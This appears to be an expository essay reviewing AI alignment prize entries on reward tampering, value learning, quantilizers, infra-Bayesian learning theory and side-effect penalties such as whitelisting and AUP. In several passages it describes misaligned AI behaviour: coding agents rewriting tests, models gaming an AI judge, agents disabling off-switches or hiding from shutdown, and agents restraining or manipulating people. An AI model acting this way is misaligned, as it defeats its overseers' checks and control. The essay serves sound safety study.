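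This objection seems right, and the theorem about decoupled data does not answer it, because comparing reports can expose a false one only where there are reports to compare. Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft. Everitt and Hutter left open how rich the data would have to be, and the June version has an unfinished sentence at this point, "There are still ways in which decoupled data can fail to".

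### From a catalogue to a test for incentives

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) replaced the prize-winning paper. It addresses the narrower question of when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward. A goal is instrumental if the agent pursues it only because it helps with something else.

Everitt and colleagues used *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decisions, its utility and everything in between. In the litter example, the robot's decision affects the points in its memory, and those points affect its utility, so the robot may have a reason to interfere with them. Simulation optimisation removes that reason by removing the link between the points and the utility. The 2018 paper was mainly a list of things to worry about, while the diagrams let a designer check a particular agent.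 They observed that people who proposed earlier methods had not always made clear which safety property a method provided, or under what assumptions.

Some of the problems in the catalogue have since appeared in language models. In the 2026 experiments with a cheap AI judge, described under the first round's first prize, models learned to get higher scores from the judge while their scores from a stronger judge fell. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, the reward function was wrong from the start. Coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work have changed the reward function itself. But this doesn't show that they plan the tampering in advance, as the agents in the paper do. A model may have made such an edit by chance during training, been rewarded for it, and learned to repeat it.

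Researchers are also still working on the problem of people misreading the situation when they give feedback. *RLHS* (2025), which cites three of Everitt's papers on corrupted reward, proposes using simulated hindsight when training models on human feedback. A person may like advice at first but think less of it after seeing its likely consequences.

### Garrabrant on designs that depend on ability

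Garrabrant received $4,000 for four LessWrong posts. One of them, "Robustness to Scale", is about proposals for safe AI that work only if the system is about as capable as its designers expect. Garrabrant described three ways such a proposal can fail.

A design is not robust to *scaling up* if it relies on the system being weak. The litter robot, for example, is safe until it is clever enough to find its own memory. Garrabrant suggested imagining that the system completely succeeds at whatever it is optimising and asking whether anyone would like the result.

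A design is not robust to *scaling down* if it relies on the system being strong. For example, an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts on those predictions might be safe if the predictions were perfect. But if they are slightly wrong and the AI bases further predictions on them, the errors can compound until it is pursuing something close to random. No design can keep working at every level of ability, but a good one should fail without doing much harm.

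*Relative scale* matters when a system has several parts. One part might propose plans while another looks for flaws in them. If the first improves faster, it will start to find plans whose flaws the second misses. Everitt and Hutter mentioned in a footnote the similar danger that an agent that improves itself would probably not improve its reward predictor too, and might even resist an upgrade to it, since the upgrade would change the agent's goal.

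Garrabrant thought designers should know when their design fails any of the three tests, but he did not insist that every design pass them all. Scaling up is the most demanding test. A developer who can reliably limit a system's capabilities may not need a design that would be safe without limits, though reliable limits may be hard to achieve.

The other three posts were about reasoning under uncertainty. Nobody could yet study very advanced AI directly, so in "Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI", Garrabrant compared four substitutes for evidence about it: current machine learning systems, individual humans, groups of humans, and abstract mathematical models.

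"Don't Condition on No Catastrophes" criticises the common practice of asking forecasters when advanced AI will arrive if no other catastrophe happens first. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2060, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in between. Then there is a 50% chance that AI arrives in 2030 and a 25% chance that it arrives in 2060 with no catastrophe before it. Someone who answers the question as asked will therefore give 2030 a two-thirds chance, and AI will seem closer only because of the risk of catastrophe. One reader agreed that precise questions are often useful, but was not convinced that people should always replace the original question with Garrabrant's.

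Garrabrant thought most highly of "Knowledge is Freedom", which defines an agent as knowing a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact in any way it likes. For example, someone does not know whether it will rain if they can carry an umbrella always or never, but not on exactly the days when it will rain.

### Armstrong on what behaviour reveals

Armstrong won $3,000 for "Resolving human values, completely and adequately" and other posts. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised him for identifying the many ways human values can be under-defined. An AI meant to serve a person needs a goal even if that person wants both to get fit and to stay on the sofa, answers the same question differently when it is reworded, or has no opinion on situations they have never thought about.

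The posts build on a theorem that Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had published in December 2017, in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. Many researchers hoped that an AI could infer what people want by watching what they do. But behaviour depends both on what someone wants and on how they turn their wants into actions:

behaviour = planner(reward)

An observer sees only the left-hand side and has to work out both parts of the right-hand side. It is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every afternoon.

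| What he wants | How he decides | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | He does what gets him what he wants | Eats cake |
| To avoid cake | He always does the opposite of what he wants | Eats cake |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed routine | Eats cake |

Watching him for another year does not help, because an observer can extend each explanation to fit anything he does. The second explanation is absurd, but the observer knows this only from experience of what people are like, not from the man's behaviour.

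Armstrong and Mindermann showed that researchers cannot infer a person's values from their behaviour just by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do. A true account of a person has to describe complicated values and complicated mistakes, whereas an account in which the person never makes a mistake and wants to do exactly what they do has to describe only the behaviour. The simplest explanations are usually useless ones of this sort, so researchers have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. These assumptions are partly judgements about how people ought to reason.

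In the winning post, Armstrong aimed for a complete set of values that was adequate rather than perfect. He thought that people who wanted an elegant theory tended either to leave out most human values or to analyse a tiny part of the problem very thoroughly. The set should not lead to disaster by the person's present standards, and any strong value should carry a lot of weight unless the person's other values strongly oppose it. The values include values about values, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.

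Another of his entries, "Using lying to detect human values", notes that people can often tell when someone is lying about their own values. This ability would be strange if values were impossible to detect. It suggests that people share assumptions about one another that an AI could use, though it does not prove those assumptions correct.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related difficulty. People value some things for their own sake and others as means to something else. Someone who chooses a well-paid job over a pleasant one may want the money only to buy a house. If an AI learns from such choices that money is good in itself, it may accumulate money and never buy the house. The paper proves for one simple example that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices produces severe misalignment when the choices reflect both means and ends. Even slight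 confusion between means and ends can be enough. A person who chooses sensibly can still mislead the learner, whereas in Armstrong's problem the observer does not know how rational the person is.

### Quantilizers

Kosoy received $2,000 for "Quantilal control for finite MDPs", a mathematical treatment of quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor had proposed in 2016 to get some of the benefit of optimisation without its extremes. A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*: how often a trusted source, such as a typical human worker, would take each possible action. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

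With q = 1%, the quantilizer never takes an action from the bottom 99%. Actions in the top 1% have to share all the probability, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before. In general, for any action *a*,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ base probability of a / q

Adding this up over all the harmful actions gives

risk under the quantilizer ≤ base risk / q

If the trusted source would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the source's plans has a risk of at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely plans and 10 are catastrophic. The top 1% contains 100,000 plans. In the worst case, these include all 10 catastrophic plans, and the quantilizer picks one of the 10 with probability 10 / 100,000, or one in ten thousand. An ordinary maximiser always takes the highest-scoring plan,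 so if that plan is catastrophic, a catastrophe is certain.

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or why. But they have to choose how much safety to give up for performance. A smaller *q* gives better plans on average but a weaker guarantee. At *q* = 0.000001, the limit in this example reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* applies the same idea to corrupted reward. Suppose 100 states appear to give a high reward and one of them is corrupt. An agent that seeks the highest reward will choose the corrupt state if that state appears to give the most. An agent that picks at random among the 100 will choose it only 1% of the time. Random selection works only if states with a truly high reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

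Kosoy dealt with agents that make a series of choices. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Quantilizing each step separately can be dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe requires two unusual actions in a row, and the trusted source takes each one time in a thousand, so the base risk is one in a million. At q = 1%, each action can become 100 times as likely, or one in ten, which raises the risk of both to one in a hundred. If the agent quantilizes over whole plans instead, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. But the number of plans grows so fast with the number of steps that an agent cannot list and rank them all.

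In Kosoy's version, the possible harm is an unknown penalty that adds up with each step. She proved that the agent can act well by this standard without remembering its whole history, and that a computer can find its policy in polynomial time. In this setting, quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Mowshowitz and Slepnev welcomed a rigorous treatment of an idea that might reduce the drawbacks of extreme optimisation.

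All these guarantees depend on the base distribution, and nobody has an exact description of how a trusted person would act. A developer could train a system to imitate the person, but Cohen and colleagues warned that an imitator can overestimate how likely the person is to do something catastrophic. It should be especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as maximising a reward. If the imitator gives a catastrophic action a probability of one in a thousand instead of the true one in a million, the quantilizer's guarantee still holds for the imitator's distribution, but its limit on the probability of that action rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten.

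### Zhu's well-meaning assistants

Zhu, an independent writer, received $1,000 for several posts. In *Reframing misaligned AGI's*, one of four that appeared together, Zhu argued that people often picture a dangerous AI as malevolent, and that this picture does not fit systems trained to win human approval. Zhu suggested imagining a personal assistant who is trying hard to help but grew up in a completely different culture, has no innate sense of pain, empathy or love, and learned everything about human values from Wikipedia. The assistant also has enormous resources and could easily fool or overpower its employer.

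Such an assistant might follow instructions in a way that seems sensible to it but that everyone else would find disastrous. Zhu compared the assistant to a brilliant but very unusual friend who has free rein to find someone a romantic partner. Explaining more carefully might not help, because the employer may be unable to identify what the assistant has misunderstood.

One reader replied that this assistant's problem is basically ignorance, which more intelligence would fix, whereas an AI with the wrong goal could understand people perfectly and still not care what they wanted. Zhu accepted the distinction and explained that the post was about only one class of systems. An AI with the right goal might well serve people once it was intelligent enough, but it might not be robust to scaling down, and could do great damage while still trying and failing to understand them.

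A companion post was about *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to be corrected or shut down by its operators. Zhu imagined an AI that takes only actions people approve of. It ends disease and hunger, and people gradually move into a virtual world where they choose to spend eternity in bliss. The last moral philosopher on Earth asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. It agrees that the people in the virtual world would have cared about the animals if they had thought about them beforehand. But those people now want to be left alone, and the AI works for their approval. Nobody loses control of the AI, yet people would have rejected this outcome at the start.

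A commenter objected that the story hardly depends on AI, since a civilisation with ordinary technology could drift into the same state. Zhu agreed that this could happen, but thought AI made it more likely by giving one group far more power than everyone else. Zhu had also claimed that such an AI would have a reason to turn people into yes-men. Another commenter pointed out that an AI can choose the action people approve of now without trying to win more approval later, and Zhu withdrew the claim.

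The LessWrong moderator who selected *Reframing misaligned AGI's* for wider attention liked its short, concrete style, which was rare in writing on alignment, but worried that a vivid comparison might mislead people. That concern is fair, because the comparison to an assistant makes one kind of failure easy to imagine without giving evidence of how likely it is. Christiano later clarified that his notion of a misaligned AI differed from Zhu's.

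## Round three: a research programme and a first attempt to limit side effects

Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda". The essay, which contains no new theorems, explains what her mathematical work was for and which problems she wanted to solve next. Alexander Turner, a newcomer to the field, received $2,500 for two posts about how to stop an AI system from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid.

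### Why Kosoy started from learning theory

Kosoy thought people might get only one chance to build a very capable AI system safely. Experiments on weaker systems are useful, but without a theory it is hard to tell which results will still hold for stronger ones. She therefore wanted mathematical proofs that a design is safe. She acknowledged in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update of the essay, that a proof is only as good as its assumptions. For example, a provably secure encryption system does not protect someone who uses their birthday as the password. But checking a proof's assumptions is easier than checking a long series of informal steps, each of which might contain a mistake.

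Learning theory is the study of how well a system can perform, and how much data it needs, when it starts out not knowing its environment. A typical result is a limit on regret, the learner's shortfall from the best policy. If the reward expresses what people want, a limit on regret also limits how badly the system can fail them. Kosoy wanted this limit to hold in every environment on the agent's list, because an agent that does well on average across the list may still do badly in the real environment.

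This approach assumes that intelligence is simple enough to have a mathematical theory. Kosoy acknowledged that nobody expects such a theory for some subjects, such as Rococo architecture. Part of her evidence that intelligence is different was that people evolved to survive in prehistoric conditions and later landed on the moon. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, it should not have worked in conditions so different from those it evolved in. One objection in the comments was that the human brain looks very much like a collection of tricks. Another was that intelligence might consist of many small innovations, each useful for a fairly broad range of tasks, just as the human body can do many kinds of physical work without a simple underlying principle. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core, a spine with jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest is refinement.

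The judges had hoped for this sort of argument. Mowshowitz and Slepnev thought the essay's most important feature was that Kosoy explained her choice of problems "in concrete enough ways to encourage productive debate and disagreement". Mathematicians need such reasons to judge whether a problem was worth solving, though they can check a proof without them. Kosoy later found that most of her programme's output was so technical that people were confused about its purpose, and that she had to keep explaining it in private conversations.

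### Traps and human values

To describe the obstacles, Kosoy started from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs a higher probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows which problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.

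One obstacle is that some of AIXI's possible environments contain traps, so nobody can prove a useful limit on its regret. Kosoy's earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning dealt with traps by giving the agent an advisor, but the advisor must have learned about them somehow. Children learn what is dangerous from their parents, who learned it from theirs, but humanity as a whole had nobody to learn from. Kosoy tentatively answered that people live in a fairly forgiving environment, where one person or a small group can rarely ruin things for everyone.

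The most sustained criticism of the essay was about this point. A commenter argued that people avoid traps by thinking, citing nuclear deterrence and CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Nobody could have discovered the danger of CFCs by trial and error in a single lifetime. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent does not know its environment at first. An agent might learn enough from safe experience to reject nuclear war without trying it. The commenter then imagined an agent that assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good. If it picked a hypothesis at random by Thompson sampling, it would start a war 5% of the time. Kosoy expected the agent to discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but she had only a sketch of how this would work.

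The commenter wanted Kosoy to give up guarantees that cover many environments and look instead for good starting beliefs about the actual universe. Kosoy thought this could paralyse an agent. If it starts out believing that raising its left arm might send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and never find out otherwise. Her point explains why an agent needs some optimism, but not how it can tell a harmless experiment from a fatal one. She conceded that the question needed much more thought. Five years later, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still included traps among its open problems.

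Another obstacle is learning human values. People who teach an AI what they want by demonstration can show it only what they are able to do. In Kosoy's example, someone turns down a game of chess against Garry Kasparov in which the loser would pay the winner $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov cannot tell whether this person expected to lose, doesn't want money or thinks there is something wrong with chess. Rewarding the AI directly avoids this difficulty, since people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. But then they have to turn everything they care about into a number, and the AI has a reason to manipulate them, as Everitt and Hutter described.

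Kosoy proposed a method called learning by teaching. One person advises another, who acts on the advice while the AI watches. Later the AI takes the advisor's place and sees which suggestions the other person adopts. If it suggests a winning chess move and the person plays it, the AI has evidence that the person wanted to win, even though they could not have found the move on their own. Some advice could corrupt the person who receives it, so the AI must first learn from the human advisor what kind of advice is safe.

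### Hypotheses with gaps

The obstacle that led to the most later work is that the real world is too complicated to appear among an agent's hypotheses. An agent can work only with hypotheses simpler than itself, but the world contains the agent and everything else. Other agents make this worse. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, she will never finish.

Kosoy suggested using incomplete hypotheses, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. She developed the idea with Alex Appel into a theory called *infra-Bayesianism*, which she explained to Filan in a 2021 interview. A standard Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability for each outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows a whole set of probabilities, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

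value of an action = the lowest expected reward that the hypothesis allows

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A machine has two levers, and each gives either 1 point or nothing. The first gives a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets the exact probabilities before every pull. A Bayesian agent first has to guess how likely the different values are, and its choice of lever may depend on that guess. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and pulls the second lever.

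Over 100 pulls, this agent can expect at least 40 points. The theory measures its regret against those 40 points, so the agent counts as successful even if the first lever would have earned it 70. It also keeps pulling the second lever however often the first would have earned points, because whatever sets the probabilities might be trying to lure it into switching. The 40-point standard is much weaker than ordinary regret, but an agent can meet it without knowing how the machine works.

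Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, and tested it on a two-lever machine with a possible trap. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 points when it pulls the 70% lever. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability.

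| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations, but it had the advantage of not needing accurate expectations. In worlds that were nearly all safe, its caution made its median regret about 100 times as high. The experiment covered only very small problems in which the agent never has to plan ahead, and Aryal and colleagues have not shown that the method works on larger ones.

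### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile Kosoy studied how fast such an agent can learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) covers repeated choices between options when each hypothesis allows a set of probabilities. She proved that for a large class of these problems, regret need only grow like √T, where T is the number of choices, but she did not show that a computer could find the right choices in a reasonable time.

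In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak solved this for a special case in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. In each round, the learner picks an option, an opponent picks any outcome probabilities that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the outcome. The options are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the chosen option to the average outcome.

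Their simplest method repeats one option many times to average out the noise. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes it treats as possible, and enlarges the set whenever it observes an average outside it. Because the set starts small, the worst cases look better than they are, so the learner tries promising options and finds out where its estimates were too optimistic. Over T choices, regret then grows roughly like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million choices. Their main method reduces this to roughly √T, or 1,000, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

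Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for any of them would solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. The efficient method may therefore be close to the limit of what is possible without further assumptions. It doesn't deal with traps, since the guaranteed reward for each option never changes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers some problems in which actions affect what happens later. In one family, a hypothesis predicts the result of a single recommended action in each situation and leaves the results of all other actions open.

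The programme has grown into a small field. Kosoy lectured on it in 2024 at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. She now works at the Technion in Haifa and at a laboratory called CORAL. MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA are among the funders of the 2025 work, and another organisation has offered a prize for contributions to the agenda. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction by Brittany Gelb, is meant to make the theory easier to approach. The theory is hard to follow, and readers had once collected $1,480 for anyone who could explain infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Nobody did exactly that, and 75% of the money went to a non-technical introduction.

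A more serious criticism is that the theory describes ideal agents, while the first dangerous AI systems may be far from ideal. Kosoy answers that real systems may approximate infra-Bayesian agents closely enough for the theory to be informative, much as engineers reason better about engines when they understand heat and work. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a large language model, and the proofs so far cover much simpler learners. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that one would arrive in time, and she wrote that most of the work remained.

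### A list of permitted changes

Turner worked on the problem of *side effects*. Suppose a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone.

An impact measure penalises change in general, and researchers had already suggested several. One adds up how far every particle is from where it started, or from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Such measures can penalise saving a vase as much as breaking one. Victoria Krakovna had described *offsetting*, in which an agent rescues a vase, collects its reward, and then breaks the vase to return the world to the state it would otherwise have been in.

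In *Worrying about the Vase*, posted under the name TurnTrout, Turner proposed *whitelisting*. The designers show the agent examples of acceptable changes, and the agent receives a penalty for any others. The list contains changes from one category of object to another, and each direction is a separate entry, so the list can include "shards to vase" without "vase to shards".

The agent may not be certain what it is looking at, so it gives each object a probability of belonging to each category. The penalty depends on how much probability moves between categories:

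penalty = weight × probability moved by changes that are not on the list

Suppose the robot assigns a 95% probability to an object being a vase and 5% to it being a pile of shards. A collision reverses these figures, moving 0.9 of the probability from "vase" to "shards". With a weight of 20, the penalty is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the direct route earns 10 points and the route around the vase earns 8, the direct route is worth 10 − 18 = −8 after the penalty, so the robot goes around.

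Categories can be too coarse, so Turner also described a version without them. A neural network represents each object as a point in space, with similar objects close together. The penalty for a change is its distance from the nearest permitted change. Suppose the space is a line and the designers allow an object to move from 1 to 7.5. A change from 2 to 7 is off by 1 at the start and 0.5 at the end, for a total distance of 1.5.

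Turner tested the version with categories in 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds, where the agents had to reach a goal as quickly as possible. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With a reasonable amount of noise in its observations, the whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking any. With more noise, it failed up to 10 levels. The test shows the penalty works when the agent has the right categories, but Turner supplied them, and supplying them is the difficult part outside a grid world.

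### Clinginess

An agent with this penalty has a reason to control people. If a child is about to knock over the vase, the robot will lose 18 points even though it has done nothing. It might lose only 1 point for the time it takes to lock the child out, so it locks the door. Turner called an agent *clingy* if it stops other people's effects as well as its own. The easiest way for a powerful agent to avoid penalties might be to put everything breakable, and possibly people, into protective storage.

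A safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI worse, but whitelisting could turn one into a system that tries to prevent unlisted changes throughout the universe. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, considered this whitelisting's most damning problem.

Turner addressed the problem in the second winning post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. The obvious solution is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and to penalize the agent only for the difference. This works if the agent makes a single choice and nobody responds to it. When people do respond, this method can penalize the agent for their decisions. Suppose a robot slides a vase along a table, and a person then decides to smash it. If the robot had done nothing, the person might have left the vase alone, so the robot gets the blame.

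Turner's method instead considers the plan one step at a time. For each step *t*, the agent imagines two futures:

possible charge at step t = effects if the agent stops after step t − effects if it stops after step t − 1

Suppose the robot slides the vase at step 3 and the person smashes it at step 4. In both futures for step 4, the robot has already moved the vase. The smashing happens in both and cancels out, so the robot is held responsible only for moving the vase.

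The agent receives a penalty only for effects that also occur when it completes the whole plan. Without this condition, a robot that pushes a vase off a table and catches it would receive a penalty for breaking the vase, even though it never broke, because the vase would have hit the floor if the robot had stopped halfway.

A commenter asked about a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which breaks it several steps later. By then the vase is on the belt in both futures, so the robot seems to escape the penalty. Turner replied that each pair of imagined futures should continue indefinitely, so the breakage would count at the step when the robot put the vase on the belt. The post had not made this clear. Turner had published it on the last day of the round, noticed the omission after the deadline, and felt uncomfortable changing an entry the judges were considering.

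The method has a serious drawback. It does not penalise the agent for what people decide to do, so the agent can avoid penalties by getting people to cause side effects for it. It could persuade or threaten someone into smashing the vase, for example. A robot might force a person at gunpoint to break a vase, or it might do something harmless, after which the person happens to break one. Turner saw no way to distinguish these two cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and an impact measure was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

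Turner suspected that this trade-off might be fundamental, because an agent has a reason to restrain people if it takes responsibility for everything they do, and a reason to use them if it takes none. The commenter who brought up the conveyor belt was less sure, because restraining people is itself a large effect, so a penalty that covers their reactions might teach the agent to leave them alone. Turner could not find a way to measure that effect without bringing back offsetting. The method also requires the agent to predict accurately how everybody would behave in futures that never happen.

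### What a list of objects leaves out

Even without other people around, whitelisting missed several kinds of damage. Turner pointed out most of them in the original post:

- A magnet can erase a hard drive without changing what kind of object it is, so the agent would pay nothing.
- An agent that stops seeing a floor as one object and starts to see it as many tiles could take it apart without penalty.
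- An object that leaves the agent's view may look as if it has disappeared, and the agent may not connect later damage with what it did.
- To cope with noisy observations, the agent ignores small shifts in its beliefs, so it could cause a forbidden change slowly enough to avoid the penalty.

The list can also be too short. An agent allowed to make only familiar changes might leave people stuck with a tolerable but disappointing future. Turner suggested letting the agent propose additions to the list, as long as it was indifferent to whether people accepted them. Otherwise, it might manipulate people into agreeing.

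Another commenter doubted that avoiding side effects would matter much in the long run. Tasks people may give an AI, such as making money or winning a war, will change many things. To choose between good and bad changes, the AI needs a detailed understanding of what people value, and with that understanding it would not need a separate penalty. Turner saw the penalty as a backup in case the AI's understanding turned out to be wrong. That is a reasonable use for a penalty, but one that makes an agent clingy or manipulative could do harm in exactly those cases.

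Demski worried that work on household robots might draw attention and money away from the dangers of much more intelligent systems, and later apologised for being so harsh with a newcomer. Turner had written that whitelisting would probably help with AI in the short and medium term, but doubted it would stay safe as systems became more capable. In a note added to the post years later, Turner rejected its assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. Turner already suspected in 2018 that the ideal measure would have far fewer parts for designers to specify, and by that September had moved on to attainable utility preservation, which needs no list of objects.

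## Round four: impact, embedded agents, correction and human error

Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave two first prizes of $7,500 in the fourth round. Turner won one for a new impact measure. Demski and Garrabrant shared the other for "Embedded Agency", a series of posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey won $2,500 for a post on getting AI systems to accept shutdown, and Wei Dai won $2,500 for two posts on how human judgement can fail.

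### Keeping other goals within reach

Whitelisting compared objects before and after an action. Turner's winning entry introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which compares what the agent could achieve before and after. Breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. The goal the designers should have given the agent is probably among the hindered goals, even if nobody has written it down. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals will therefore usually protect its ability to pursue the right one.

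*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a game with many rounds. The designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and correct the function. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can redirect it. If it has wrecked expensive equipment, correcting the reward function won't undo the damage.

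Under AUP, the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals as well as the main reward R. For each auxiliary goal, the agent estimates its attainable utility Q, the total reward it could collect if it took a certain action now and then devoted itself to that goal. It never actually pursues these goals. It only pays a penalty for changing its prospects, compared with doing nothing for one step:

penalty(a) = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

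adjusted reward(a) = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) / scale

The scale is usually the sum of the attainable utilities if the agent does nothing, so the units of the auxiliary goals make no difference. The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. It earns 1 point for going straight through the vase and 0.9 for the slower route around it. To keep the arithmetic simple, each route counts as a single action, and there are three auxiliary goals with invented values.

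| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by the window | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Keep the vase upright | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stack boxes by the far wall | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total change | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. With λ = 0.67, the value used in the main experiments, the two routes are worth

through: 1 − 0.67 × 8/20 = 0.73

around: 0.9 − 0.67 × 2/20 = 0.83

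The robot goes around. If λ were below 1/3, it would break the vase.

AUP also penalizes the robot for getting better at stacking boxes, even though designers would not normally mind. Turner and colleagues counted gains in ability as well as losses because of shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could hide, and it would then be able to pursue almost any goal much better than if it had done nothing. AUP counts this gain as a very large change, whereas a penalty that counted only losses would ignore it.

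### Tests in small and larger worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with a different side effect for the agent to avoid. They normally used 30 auxiliary goals, generated at random. They compared AUP with an ordinary learning agent and with *relative reachability*, a measure by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

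| Test | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP without a world model | AUP with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing about | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
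| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt that will break it | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Five random goals were enough in the Options test. If the ability to pursue one goal were largely unrelated to the ability to pursue another, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "leave the crate where someone can move it". The result supports Turner's idea that these abilities tend to rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small.

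The version without a world model failed the Correction test because it looked only one step ahead. The agent there has two steps in which to disable the switch before it shuts down. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, and each point counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, but the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250.

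The successful version simulated doing nothing for several more steps, up to the ninth, by which point the inactive agent had shut down. But it had a perfect model of the grid. An agent in an ordinary building would have to learn such a model, and an effect that appeared after its forecast ended could still go unpenalized.

AUP's advantage over relative reachability is smaller than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if, like AUP, it compared each step with inaction and penalised gains as well as losses. They attributed AUP's better results to those two choices. AUP is also more practical, because relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, and the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable.

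Nobody had yet shown that AUP could work in a large world either. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. SafeLife's developers thought AUP needed further research before it could be used in such environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many, though not all, of the side effects, with modest overhead. This is better evidence than the results from the five grid worlds, though SafeLife is still a game with simple rules.

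### What AUP leaves open

Some of the difficulties follow from the formula. It does not penalise side effects that leave the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals unchanged. It also compares actions with doing nothing, which is a sensible baseline for a robot standing in a factory but not for one driving a lorry on a motorway.

Choosing λ is also difficult. If it is above 1 in the grid worlds, the agent never finishes its task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every attainable utility to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is reassuring only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour.

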